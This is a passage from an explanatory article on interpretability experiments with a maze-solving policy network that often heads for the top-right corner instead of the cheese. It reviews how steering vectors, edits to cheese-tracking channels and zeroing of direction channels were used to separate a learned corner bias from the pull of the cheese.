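The main difficulty is that cheese was present in all these runs, so even better statistics could not distinguish a strong tendency to head for the corner from a weak response to the cheese. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the network's response to the cheese without changing the maze.

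## Weakening one goal and strengthening another with steering vectors

Mini and colleagues changed that response with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that an experimenter adds to or subtracts from a network's activations every time the network runs. One vector weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese, and another strengthened its tendency to move toward the top-right corner.

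### How the cheese vector works

To compute the cheese vector, the researchers put the mouse on its starting square and made two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without. They ran the network on both and recorded the activations at a layer about halfway through, 32,768 numbers in all. The cheese vector is the first set of activations minus the second:

cheese vector = *A*(cheese, start) − *A*(no cheese, start)

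Here *A* stands for the activations, which depend on whether the picture contains cheese and on which square the mouse occupies. The mouse then moves through the maze with the cheese in view. At every step, the researchers subtract the same vector at the same layer, and the later layers complete the computation from the result:

edited activations = *A*(cheese, current square) − cheese vector

On the starting square, the two *A*(cheese, start) terms cancel and leave *A*(no cheese, start), which is what the network would compute if the cheese were gone. On other squares, the terms may not cancel, because the vector still comes from the starting square. In a 2023 post, Turner, who supervised the project, gives an example with made-up values for two activations. On the starting square, they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the vector is (1, 1). If the activations on a later square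 are (0, 0), subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), but the network might not produce those values on that square without cheese.

The difference between the edit and real deletion is probably smaller than this example suggests. At this layer, each activation depends on only part of the picture. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect about 10 by 10 of the 16 by 16 positions on a channel's map, and cheese in a corner only 5 by 5. The mouse's influence is similarly limited. Subtracting the vector can therefore differ from deleting the cheese only at positions that the cheese can affect and that the mouse can also affect from either its starting square or its current one. If the cheese is more than about 16 squares across or up from both of those squares, the two are the same. Many mazes are too small for this, but the two should differ most when the mouse starts near the cheese or comes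 near it.

An advantage of using a single pair of pictures is that they differ only in the cheese. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes a different method for an agent that can reach its goal by two routes. The method compares the activations from every step of successful runs along one route with those from runs along the other. This uses much more data, but the agent stands on different squares in the two groups, so the vector may also encode the agent's position.

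### The effect at the decision square

Mini and colleagues measured the effect of subtracting the cheese vector in 100 mazes. At the decision square, the median probability of the action that leads to the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the action that leads to the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of standing still or turning back hardly changed. The probability of the cheese action increased noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Subtracting larger or smaller multiples of the vector made no appreciable difference.

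In the additive model of a fork, the log-odds of turning toward the cheese are the pull of the cheese minus the lean toward the corner. They were about 1.4 before the edit and −3.5 after it. If the edit removed the pull completely and did nothing else, the lean would be about 3.5 logits and the pull about 4.9. This calculation treats two medians as if they came from one maze and ignores the other actions, so the numbers are only illustrative.

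The researchers worried that they might simply be damaging the network, which could also stop the mouse from pursuing cheese. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size to the activations. The policy became incoherent, with weak and scattered movements instead of a clear route. With the cheese vector, the mouse still moved competently through the maze, so the size of the edit can't explain its effect.

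A random vector is a fairly weak control because it is unlike anything the network normally computes. A cheese vector from a different maze is a better one. When the researchers took the vector from seed 0 and subtracted it in seed 3, where the cheese was in a different place, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. So an edit that has a strong effect in one maze can have little effect in another, and the difference seems to depend on where the cheese is.

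### Hiding the cheese at one location

The team first hypothesized that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more, and a vector from one maze should have worked in any other. But adding it had almost no effect on the probability of the cheese action, and the vector from maze seed 0 failed in maze seed 3.

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector instead changes whether the network detects cheese at a particular place in the picture. Subtracting it would remove the signal that cheese is there, while adding it would only repeat a signal the network already has, which might make no difference.

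This hypothesis predicts that a cheese vector will work in a different maze if the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues found that the vector from seed 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but the same cheese location. Vectors often transferred even when the cheese's position differed by up to two squares in each direction. This fits the coarseness of the channels, because each position on a 16 by 16 map is about one and a half squares wide on the 25 by 25 grid, so a two-square shift is only slightly more than one position on the map. The researchers judged these transfers by eye and did not report a success rate for each distance.

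Mini and colleagues also compared the edited network with the unedited network in the same maze without cheese. The mouse behaved almost identically in the two conditions in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. They conclude that hiding the cheese at one location approximates the vector's effect well but does not fully account for it.

The evidence supports that conclusion, and the way the vector is limited makes it more plausible. At this layer, the vector can be nonzero only at positions the cheese can affect. It leaves the rest of the map unchanged, so it could hardly reduce motivation in general.

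Before testing other networks from the same series, Turner gave an 80% probability that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly work on at least 7 of the 14 networks trained with other cheese regions. It worked on 12, though the effect on the 14 by 14 network was less clean. The results were unclear for the 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 networks, which seldom or never pursued cheese anyway. The networks also differed in how they responded to adding the vector. In seed 0, adding it made the 6 by 6 network seek cheese more, so the response to cheese isn't always at its maximum when cheese is visible. This complicates the idea that adding the vector only repeats a signal.

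Turner counted the method as working if the mouse became much less inclined to move toward the cheese. He did not report how often each edited network then went to the corner. That measurement would show whether the tendency to go there weakens as the training region grows, without the complication that cheese far from the corner is unfamiliar.

For the 5 by 5 network, the cheese vector gives good evidence that the mouse goes toward the corner even when the later layers receive little or no signal from the cheese. This rules out misreading the position of visible cheese as the only reason it goes there. But if the edit mostly hides the cheese, the edited mouse is in nearly the same situation as a mouse in a maze without cheese, and the result can't distinguish a constant tendency to go toward the corner from one that appears only when no cheese is in view.

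### The top-right vector

If the corner tendency has its own signal in the network, an experimenter might be able to change it directly. Turner tried to find a second useful vector in January 2023 and failed. He later succeeded with the help of Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more inclined to go to the top right when the maze let it get closer to the extreme top-right corner.

Turner copied a maze and added a corridor to the copy so that the mouse could reach a higher square, at the extreme top right. He ran the network on both versions with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese unchanged. To get the top-right vector, he subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the maze with the corridor. (The main text of the paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, but its appendix and Turner's post both give this one.) He then added the vector at every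 step while the mouse moved through a maze without the corridor. In Turner's experience, the extra square had to be reachable, and an isolated empty square in the corner was not enough.

Mini and colleagues report that adding the vector strongly increased the probability of the top-right action at decision squares across 100 mazes. Turner's individual examples, in the table, show more of the vector's effects. The multiple is the number by which he multiplied the vector before adding it.

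| Maze the vector came from | Maze where Turner added it | Multiple | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | Seed 0 | 0.5 | Minor |
| Seed 0 | Seed 0 | 1 | Goes to the extreme top right and no longer stops short |
| Seed 0 | Seed 0 | 5 | Goes up the right-most column, with little further change |
| Seed 0 | Seed 0 | 10 | Still roughly reasonable |
| Seed 0 | Seed 0 | 20 | Breaks down, with more moves down and left |
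| Seed 2 | Seed 2 | 1 | Much more likely to reach the corner |
| Seed 22 | Seed 22 | 1 | Heads for the top right, where it had headed for a dead end |
| Seed 1 (small) | Seed 1 | 1 | None |
| Seed 0 | Seed 2 | 1 | Goes to the corner |
| Seed 0 | Seed 28 | 1 | Tends to go up and then right, but not quite to the corner |
| Seed 1 (small) | Seed 60 (large) | 1 | Goes to the middle of the maze |

At small multiples, scaling up the vector looks like turning up a motivation. On seed 0, half the vector had a small effect and the whole vector had a large one. But the effect then levelled off, and at 20 times the vector, the mouse became more likely to move away from the corner. This last result is probably weak evidence about the corner tendency, because multiplying a vector by 20 produces activations far from any that the network computed in training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals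 of neural networks, argues more generally that shifting activations along a straight line often doesn't match how a network arranges its internal representations.

Turner was surprised that the top-right vector worked in other mazes, since he expected information about the corner to be mixed up with information about the walls. The cheese vector suggests an explanation. It transfers when the cheese is in roughly the same place in the picture, and the extreme top right is in roughly the same place in all large mazes. The game surrounds a small maze with solid wall to fill the 25 by 25 grid, so its top-right corner lies near the middle of the picture. This probably explains why the vector from seed 1 sent the mouse to the middle of seed 60. If so, the vector attracts the mouse to the part of the picture where the corridor was, even when that part isn't the top right of the mouse's current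 maze.

Turner also found that smaller mazes were usually less affected by their own vectors, and didn't know why. One possible reason is that strengthening the mouse's tendency to go to the corner can't change its route much if a small maze has few forks and the mouse already reaches the corner.

### Combining the two vectors

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top right, as if each edit had its usual effect. They had thought the two edits might interfere with each other.

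The two vectors might not interfere with each other when the cheese is far from the corner. At this layer, the cheese vector changes the part of the map around the cheese, and the top-right vector changes the part around the extra corridor, so the two edits mostly change different numbers. They could still interfere in the later layers, which combine information from the whole map. A harder test would put the cheese close to the corner, so that both vectors change the same part of the map.

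A commenter on Turner's post proposed a more exact test of whether the effects add up. Write *D*(*s*, *t*) for the change in the network's output after adding *s* times the cheese vector and *t* times the top-right vector. The effects are additive if

*D*(*s*, *t*) = *D*(*s*, 0) + *D*(0, *t*)

The published example supports additivity only roughly, and only for *s* = −1 and *t* = 1. Even exact additivity at these values would not show that the network itself adds a pull toward the cheese to a pull toward the corner, because hiding the cheese and opening a corridor could have additive effects on a network that combines the two influences differently.

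### Why subtracting the top-right vector does nothing

Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. Mini and colleagues found no decrease at the decision squares of their 100 mazes. In Turner's examples from seeds 0 and 2, subtraction had almost no effect anywhere in the maze. By contrast, subtracting the cheese vector in this network makes the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it does not make the mouse more likely to go there.

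Low starting probabilities may hide some of the effect at decision squares. In the unedited network, the median probability of the cheese action was 0.81, so in half of the mazes the top-right action had a probability of at most 0.19, with much more room to rise than to fall. But this can't explain the results for seeds 0 and 2, because Turner looked at every square of those mazes, including many where the mouse was heading up or right and the probability of doing so could have fallen.

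Another commenter on Turner's post explained the asymmetry of the top-right vector by what the network detects. The original maze has no corridor to the extreme top right, so adding the vector supplies a signal for one, while subtracting it has no signal to remove. Grietzer's account of the cheese vector describes the reverse case, in which the signal is already present, so subtracting the vector can remove it and adding the vector has little effect.

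The network's arithmetic makes this explanation more plausible. Many of its layers apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose, for example, that an activation is −0.2 in the original maze and 0.6 when the corridor is open, so the vector's entry is 0.8. Adding the vector in the original maze gives 0.6, which passes through ReLU. Subtracting it gives −1.0, but ReLU turns both −1.0 and the original −0.2 into zero, so the subtraction has no effect. ReLU isn't the whole explanation, because the network also has connections that carry activations around some layers without applying ReLU first, so negative values can still affect the output. ReLU also puts no upper limit on positive numbers, so it doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector has so little effect.

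Someone objected, in a reply to this commenter, that the network might use the corridor to compute a general attraction to the top right. If the vector contained that attraction, subtracting it should weaken the mouse's tendency with or without a corridor. The failure of subtraction therefore suggests that the vector affects an earlier stage, where the network represents the layout of the maze but has not yet computed the attraction. The same person suggested trying the method at later layers, where a vector might contain the attraction itself. Turner had picked the existing layer by trying the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one that gave interesting results, so it may be a poor place to look for this attraction.

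The asymmetry is evidence against one simple account of the corner tendency, in which a single signal in the network sets the tendency's strength and the top-right vector changes that signal. If this were right, the experimenter should be able to weaken the tendency as well as strengthen it, at least until the signal reached zero. In seeds 0 and 2 the mouse still had a clear tendency to go up or right, so the signal would not already have been at zero.

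Despite this result, the tendency may still be removable. The vector comes from the difference that one extra corridor makes, but the mouse heads toward the top right even in mazes without that corridor, so whatever drives it there may not be part of that difference. A better attempt would build the vector more like the cheese vector. The experimenter would take an ordinary maze, fill in the squares at its top right, and subtract the activations of the filled maze from those of the original. That vector would represent something present in the ordinary maze. If subtracting it stopped the mouse from heading to the corner, the tendency would depend on detecting open squares there. If the mouse still went up and right, the tendency would have to come from something else, such as the mouse's own position or a bias in the later layers.

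### An open path or a stronger drive

Mini and colleagues hypothesize that the network tracks how high a priority it gives to reaching the top-right corner, and that the vector raises this priority. A commenter on Turner's post proposed that the vector changes what the network perceives and leaves its values alone. Suppose, as a deliberate simplification, that the agent values being at horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y* by the formula

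value = *x* + *y* + 10 × (1 if it has found the cheese, otherwise 0)

The agent's choice then depends partly on the highest value of *x* + *y* that it can reach. If it detects an open path to the extreme top right, going there becomes more attractive relative to going to the cheese, even though the formula hasn't changed. This reading also explains why subtraction failed, since there was no open path to remove.

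The way Turner built the vector favours the commenter's reading. When he adds a maze's own vector while the mouse is on the starting square, the activations of the original maze cancel, and the later layers receive exactly the activations for the maze with the corridor. The same holds on other squares as long as the starting square and the mouse are both far enough from the corridor. The edit is then equivalent to showing the network a different picture, and Grietzer had already noticed that the mouse goes to the top right more often when shown such pictures. The exact equivalence fails when the mouse is near the corridor or the vector comes from another maze, so those cases leave more room for other explanations.

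Changing what the network perceives could still change the strength of a drive, if the network computes a stronger attraction to the corner whenever it detects a path there. Turner thought it reasonable to say that the vector made the network want the corner more, at least in some mazes, though he could imagine changing his mind. He defined "wants X" as "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". By that definition, an illusory corridor that steers the mouse to the corner also makes it want the corner more, so the vector could both create the illusion and strengthen the want.

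The two explanations do differ on where the mouse should go if the corridor is somewhere else. An experimenter could open a path to the extreme top left, compute a vector in the same way, and add it in an ordinary maze. If the vector only makes the network detect an open path, and the mouse values height and rightward position, it should go left only when the gain in height is worth the loss of rightward position. If the network instead treats the end of any such path as a target, the mouse should go there regardless. The trip to the middle of seed 60 hints at the second explanation, but it is a single example, and the vector came from a much smaller maze.

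Neither outcome would show how well one fixed vector can represent the change at every square. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a steering vector worked better when the activation differences used to compute it pointed in similar directions. Each maze vector comes from only one pair of pictures, so there are no multiple differences to compare. But the same check is easy to run in a maze by computing the difference with the mouse on each square and measuring how closely each one matches the vector from the starting square.

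## Overriding the target inside the network

Subtracting the cheese vector leaves the mouse with little or no target. Testing whether its tendency to head for the corner stays the same while it pursues something requires giving it different targets in the same maze. Mini and colleagues did this by changing activations that carry the cheese's position to the later layers.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

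The layer where the researchers subtracted the cheese vector has 128 channels. Grietzer looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed channel 55, which had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive values moved with it. The researchers then checked all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that behaved this way. Because several channels carry this information, the network should still be able to locate the cheese after losing one. Setting channel 55 to zero made the mouse seek cheese slightly less, with no other visible effect.

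The copies may not be interchangeable. In the comments on an earlier write-up by Mini and colleagues, one of the researchers suggested that channels such as 42 and 88 each start a cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 redirected the mouse much as editing channel 55 did, while channel 42 seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top right.

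Trim and Grayston found no channel specific to the cheese in the earlier layers they inspected. In the first layer, activations marked walls, paths and corners. In the next layer they examined, several channels responded near the mouse, but none responded only at the cheese. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese because training always put it in similar places, or that it might identify the cheese only in deeper layers. The eleven channels lie somewhat deeper, which favours the second explanation.

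### Borrowing activations from another maze

A channel with high values at the cheese could also carry other information, for example about nearby walls. Mini and colleagues tested this with a method called resampling. They ran the network on a second maze and saved the activations of the eleven channels. Then they ran it on the original maze and overwrote those channels with the saved values, leaving the other 117 unchanged.

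If the eleven channels depend only on the position of the cheese, replacing their values with those from another maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if its own cheese were there.

The researchers replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes at the decision squares of 200 mazes. This changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

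The 40% is not a success rate for redirecting the mouse, because the new position may lie beyond the same exit as the old one, in which case the most likely action should stay the same. The other 117 channels also still come from the picture with the real cheese, so any cheese signal in them counteracts the change.

Another comparison gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every open square. As a control, they did the same with eleven other channels picked at random.

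| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the position of the cheese differed. But they also had a larger effect than the control channels when the cheese was in the same place, which is odd if they carry only its position. Mini and colleagues suspect that they had selected channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's actions. Consistent with this, resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% and 0.31% in the two conditions, while resampling channel 52, which they picked at random, changed them by 0.06% in both.

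An average over all squares is also a poor way to detect a change of destination. If the mouse turns the other way at one fork and behaves as before on 200 other squares, it may end up somewhere else, but the average will hardly change. A commenter suggested giving more weight to the squares that the mouse is likely to visit.

### Changing a single activation

Resampling replaces 2,816 activations, 256 in each of the eleven channels. Mini and colleagues found that they could often redirect the mouse by changing just one. They chose a position on the map of channel 55, set the activation there to +5.5 and let the later layers finish the computation. They repeated the edit at every step, so the artificial target stayed in place as the mouse moved. Real cheese usually produces a value of about 0.6 in this channel, so the edit is about nine times the natural signal. The researchers tuned that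 strength by hand on the maze from seed 0.

With this change to one of 32,768 activations, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position, though not always, just as it doesn't always go to real cheese. In seed 0, the edit worked reliably for targets in the top half of the maze and less well in the bottom half. When the team edited all eleven channels in three randomly generated mazes, they could not redirect the mouse in one.

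A team member estimated off the cuff that editing eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. A stronger tendency to go up than to go right would predict such a difference, but a simple attraction to the top right would not, because both corners are about equally far from it in a straight line. The team did not count successes for the two corners.

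The single edit leaves the rest of channel 55 unchanged, including its response to the real cheese. The researchers also tried setting the whole channel to −0.2 except for a high value at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well as the single edit did and made it slightly less attracted to the real cheese. In the demonstrations with cheese present, the artificial target therefore competed with both the cheese and any tendency to head toward the corner.

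Commenters disagreed about whether the edit changes the mouse's motivation or only its belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that normally follows the cheese. That would include a signal for the cheese's position. One commenter, CatGoddess, accepted that changing such a belief can redirect the mouse, but doubted that it would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans.

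Whether the edit changes the mouse's goal or only its belief about where the cheese is, it gives the mouse a new destination, which is what a test of the tendency requires. But if it changes only the belief, the mouse is still pursuing cheese, so the experiment shows what happens when the target is in a different place, not when the agent wants a different kind of thing.

### Measuring how directly the mouse reaches a square

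To compare targets across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues defined the normalized path probability. If the direct route from the start to a square takes *n* steps, and the network gives the correct action at each step the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

normalized path probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The product in brackets is the chance that the mouse walks the route without a pause or wrong turn. The *n*th root turns this into a geometric mean, a kind of average probability per step. Without the root, distant squares would score much lower than near ones even if the mouse were equally likely to make the right move at every step.

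Suppose a route has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their product is 0.22, so the mouse has a 22% chance of walking straight to the square. The score is the fourth root of the product, 0.68.

On a long route, the score can be high even if the mouse nearly always goes wrong at one fork. If the mouse takes the correct step with probability 0.95 at 19 squares and 0.05 at the fork, the score is still 0.82. The probabilities at a decision square are therefore a more sensitive measure of the choice there than the score is.

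Pauses lower the score as much as wrong turns do. A mouse that steps forward with probability 0.65, stands still with probability 0.30 and steps back with probability 0.05 will almost certainly reach a target at the end of a corridor, but it scores 0.65. The score also doesn't show whether the mouse stops at the target. A square on the way to the corner can score highly because the mouse walks through it anyway, so a high score there isn't evidence that an edit worked.

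Random behaviour also doesn't correspond to a single score. Mini and colleagues explain that the network has 15 outputs for its five actions, with three each for left and right, one each for up and down, and seven for standing still. If all 15 were equally likely, the mouse would move right with probability 0.20 but up with probability only 0.07. The network would therefore score three times as high along a horizontal corridor as along a vertical one.

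### Squares that are hard to target

Mini and colleagues calculated this score for every open square in 100 mazes and displayed the results as heatmaps. They removed the cheese from the mazes so it would not be a competing target. For each square, they compared five conditions.

| Condition | Change for each target square |
|---|---|
| Unedited network | None |
| Channel 55 | One activation set to +5.5 |
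| Seven channels | One activation in each set to +2.3 |
| All eleven channels | One activation in each set to +1.0 |
| Real cheese | Cheese placed on the target, with no edit to the network |

When the maze has no cheese, the unedited network's scores directly measure where the mouse tends to go. They were higher on and near the top-right path than elsewhere. A fixed tendency to head to the top right would produce this preference, but so would a fallback that applies only when there is no cheese.

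Editing the activations raised the scores. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. The difference of 0.048 compounds because it applies at every step. If every step of a 20-step route had these probabilities, the mouse would be about four times as likely to complete the route without a mistake with the eleven-channel edit.

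The researchers tuned the strength of both edits, and even larger edits to channel 55 alone did not match the results of editing several channels. This suggests that the later layers use more than one of these channels, so a strong signal in channel 55 does not fully replace the others.

The scores also depended on how far the target was from the top-right path. For the seven-channel edit, the researchers counted the steps from each square to the nearest square on that path and averaged the scores at each distance. The average was about 0.9 for targets on the path, fell below 0.3 by 25 steps away, and stayed near 0.2 out to 50 steps.

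Some of that fall could come from maze size. Small mazes have no squares far from the path, so the far end of the curve comes only from large mazes, where all three edits worked less well. A separate curve for each maze size would show how much of the fall remains when size is constant.

When the mouse didn't reach its artificial target, it usually went to the historical goal region in the top right, though it could have wandered or got stuck anywhere. Mini and colleagues show 36 mazes in which they replaced the eleven channels with values from mazes that had cheese in the top right or the bottom right. With the bottom-right values, the mouse still went to the top right in most cases. They also tried the +5.5 edit in 15 mazes, where the mouse generally went to the historical goal region if a target far from the top-right path failed to attract it.

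The resampling examples contained real cheese, and in the failures the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the artificial target. It is therefore hard to explain those failures by the mouse being drawn to the real cheese. But the edit may have replaced most of the real cheese's signal with a bottom-right signal that the later layers hardly responded to. The mouse would then have had nearly no target, and the fallback would explain the result as well as a constant lean would.

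### Comparing the scores with a fixed lean

In the additive model, the fixed lean toward the corner helps the mouse on every step along the top-right path. Once the route to the target leaves that path, the mouse would have to turn back to reach the corner, so the lean works against every further step toward the target.

The table applies this to whole routes, using the earlier invented values of 2 for the pull and 1.5 for the lean. Each step counts as a choice between moving toward the target and moving away from it. The last column is the score with a target divided by the score without one.

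| Share of the route off the top-right path | Score with a target | Score without a target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Half | 0.78 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| All | 0.62 | 0.18 | 3.4 |

A fixed lean can produce a score that falls with distance from the path and then levels off, as the measured score does. The level where it flattens is harder to compare, because the real mouse can also stand still.

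The model also predicts that an edit will help everywhere, even where the final score is low. Mini and colleagues checked this by dividing the score with the edit by the score without it, and the ratio was above 1 at every distance. The edit therefore had an effect even far from the path, where the score was low because the unedited mouse was already less likely to go to those squares.

However, the size of the ratio doesn't fit a constant pull. In the model, the ratio should grow as more of the route lies off the path, because the edit can help most where the unedited mouse is least likely to go. The published curve peaks at about 5 for targets near the path and then declines.

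The simplest explanation within the model is that the pull weakens with distance. A lean that weakened with distance would also reduce the ratio, but it would raise the edited score, which stays low. A pull of *T* can multiply the probability of a step by at most e^*T*, so a ratio of 5 requires a pull of at least 1.6. At a distant square where the edited score is 0.2, a ratio of 2 would require a pull of about 0.8.

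The pull could plausibly be weaker far from the path, because training never included cheese far from the corner. This would also fit the earlier regression on corner distance. The fall in the scores therefore isn't a direct measure of the lean, because it combines the lean with a pull that depends on the target's position.

If the target's pull can vary, the curves no longer rule out a fallback, a lean toward the corner that fades as that pull grows. Such a lean would send the mouse toward the corner whenever the target is far away and its signal is weak. To distinguish it from a constant lean, an experimenter could look at single forks and choose targets on either side that pull equally hard.

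Mazes where the edit leaves the mouse's most likely route unchanged don't distinguish the two explanations either. In the additive model, a pull of 1.4 against a lean of 1.5 raises the chance of taking the target's exit from 18% to 48%, which leaves the corner exit slightly more likely. A network that selects a single destination could also keep its old route until the artificial signal was strong enough. Raising the edited activation from zero in small steps would help to tell them apart. If the pull grows with the activation, the additive model predicts that the log-odds at the fork will change gradually, while a network that switches destinations should show a sudden jump.

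### Why real cheese works better

Putting real cheese on the target square produced higher scores than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. If so, editing the eleven channels reproduces only part of the signal from real cheese, and this incomplete signal, rather than the agent's lean, explains part of the shortfall.

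The edits differ from real cheese in other ways. The channels are coarser than the game grid, so an edit can't mark a square as precisely as a piece of cheese does. A single value of +5.5 is far above what the cheese normally produces, and the later layers may respond to it differently.

Newer methods fit or recalculate the edit instead of setting it by hand. *Policy Gradient Steering* adjusts two layers of a small navigation network together. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) uses a separate steering policy to choose new edits for a group of robots at every step. Both leave the original network's parameters unchanged.

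In the additive model, real cheese pulls the agent more strongly than the edits do, so its higher scores don't rule out a lean of the same size in both cases.

Incomplete edits also can't fully explain why the mouse fails to reach its targets, because even without an edit it misses real cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square. A distance curve for real cheese would show how much of the fall with distance remains when the signal is complete. The published curves use the seven-channel edit, but the heatmap experiment already produced the scores needed for a real-cheese curve.

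## Direction signals near the network's output

Mini and colleagues edited the network about halfway through, where the eleven cheese-tracking channels mark a place on the map. To move, the mouse also needs a direction from its current square. Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for signals of this direction in the last convolutional layer. The only two layers after it combine activations from the whole map to score the actions. The study was a final project for ARENA, an AI safety research training programme, and used the software that Mini's team had built for the same network.

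### One wall and channel 121

Betley made two mazes that differ by a single wall. In one, the mouse has to go up to get the cheese, and in the other it has to go right. If part of the network has the same activations in both mazes, it can't be what distinguishes the two moves. If its activations differ a lot, compared with how much they usually vary between mazes, it might be.

Channel 121 had the strongest effect. Betley rotated the two mazes to get eight and summed the channel's activations in each. The total was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. (No activation in this layer is negative, so none cancel out in the sum.) The pattern also held in random mazes of various sizes. Channel 73 works the same way for "right".

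Eight more channels with strong effects seemed to represent directions. Some represent one direction, such as channel 112 (left), and others two, such as channel 7 (up or right). Betley confirmed the meaning in random mazes only for channels 121 and 73.

Such clear signals may depend partly on how the game builds its mazes. Betley noticed that the mazes follow a regular grid, so on every second square of a route the mouse can only continue straight or turn back. He wondered whether a clear "go up" channel would exist in less regular mazes.

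### When "up" leads to the corner

To see what happens when the cheese moves, Betley put the mouse on the decision square of 25 by 25 mazes and kept cases where channel 121 had a total above 30. The sample had 1,000 cases with cheese in the historical goal region and 1,000 with cheese elsewhere. The table compares where "up" led with the network's most likely move.

| Cheese location | "Up" leads to | Most likely move is up | Most likely move is not up |
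|---|---|---|---|
| Historical goal region | Cheese | 99.5% | 0% |
| Historical goal region | Corner | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elsewhere | Cheese | 34.7% | 4.4% |
| Elsewhere | Corner | 60.4% | 0.5% |

When the cheese was in its usual region, a high total nearly always indicated the direction of the cheese. These were decision squares, where the corner lay in another direction, so the signal distinguished the cheese from the corner even though they were only a few squares apart. Channel 121 therefore does not simply signal the corner.

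When the cheese was elsewhere, "up" led to the corner in 61% of cases, but the mouse still went up in 95%. Betley concludes that the final layers treat the signal as they did in training, although it no longer reliably indicates the way to the cheese. The signal's errors were not random, because "up" always led to the cheese or the corner, never into a dead end or back to the start.

Channel 73 failed in almost the same way, so Betley checked three times that he had not analysed the same channel twice. The mouse went right in 98 of every 100 cases with a high total and cheese elsewhere. This led to the cheese in 33 of them and to the corner in 65.

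The mouse reached the cheese in most runs in Mini and colleagues' larger sample, so these figures don't mean that it usually heads for the corner. Betley used only the largest mazes and cases with a strong "up" signal. If the corner lies up and the mouse turns right for the cheese, channel 121 is probably low, so the case doesn't appear in the table.

The 61% also doesn't measure how strongly the channel is biased toward the corner. The route to the top-right corner probably starts by going up more often than the route to a randomly placed piece of cheese, so "up" would lead to the corner more often even if the channel had no such bias. Correcting for this requires knowing how often "up" leads to the corner and how often it leads to the cheese at decision squares in general.

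We also can't tell from the table whether other channels add a further push toward the corner. The mouse followed a high signal in 99% of cases where "up" led to the corner, but in only 89% where it led to the cheese. A further push could explain that difference. But with channel 73, the mouse followed the signal in every case where it led to the cheese and in 97% where it led to the corner, so the difference doesn't replicate.

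Betley also found that channel 121 was less likely to point to the cheese when the cheese was farther from the top-right corner. The same distance was the best predictor of the mouse's behaviour in the earlier regression, so the cause of that effect seems to act before the final layers. However, the difference between the two halves of the table is probably inflated, because the decision square is also closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in its usual region. Betley did not control for this. A fairer comparison would place the cheese just outside the region and match the distances.

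### Zeroing the channel

Channel 121 could have high values whenever the mouse goes up but not cause that movement. To test this, Betley set the whole channel to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so an "up" signal should usually do more harm than good. Betley used 15 by 15 mazes because the mouse rarely reaches cheese in that corner in 25 by 25 mazes. He also ran the unedited network in the same mazes.

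| | Unedited network found the cheese | Unedited network missed the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Edited network found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited network missed the cheese | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The edit raised the success rate from 40% to 52%. (The four figures add up to 98%, but the missing 2% is too small to reverse the result.) The success rates alone would not show how many mazes changed in each direction. The mouse might have started succeeding in 12% of the mazes and stopped succeeding in none, or started succeeding in 40% and stopped in 28%. The second result would suggest that the edit had mostly scrambled the mouse's routes.

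The paired counts show 157 mazes gained and 35 lost. Some of these changes are probably luck, because the mouse samples its moves and can succeed on one run and fail on the next in the same maze. But luck alone should produce about as many losses as gains, and a split this uneven would be about as unlikely as 157 heads in 192 coin tosses. The 35 losses could all be luck, or some could be from mazes where the way to the cheese led up and the signal was helping. Running the unedited network twice on the same mazes would show how many changes to expect from luck.

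This is good evidence that high values in channel 121 cause the mouse to go up. It is weaker evidence that the edit reduced a tendency to go to the corner, because a mouse that goes up less often should reach the bottom right more often, whatever was making it go up. A useful check would be to put the cheese in the top left, where the mouse should reach it less often with channel 121 zeroed and more often with channel 73 zeroed. In 42% of mazes, the mouse missed the cheese with or without the edit, so removing this one signal often wasn't enough.

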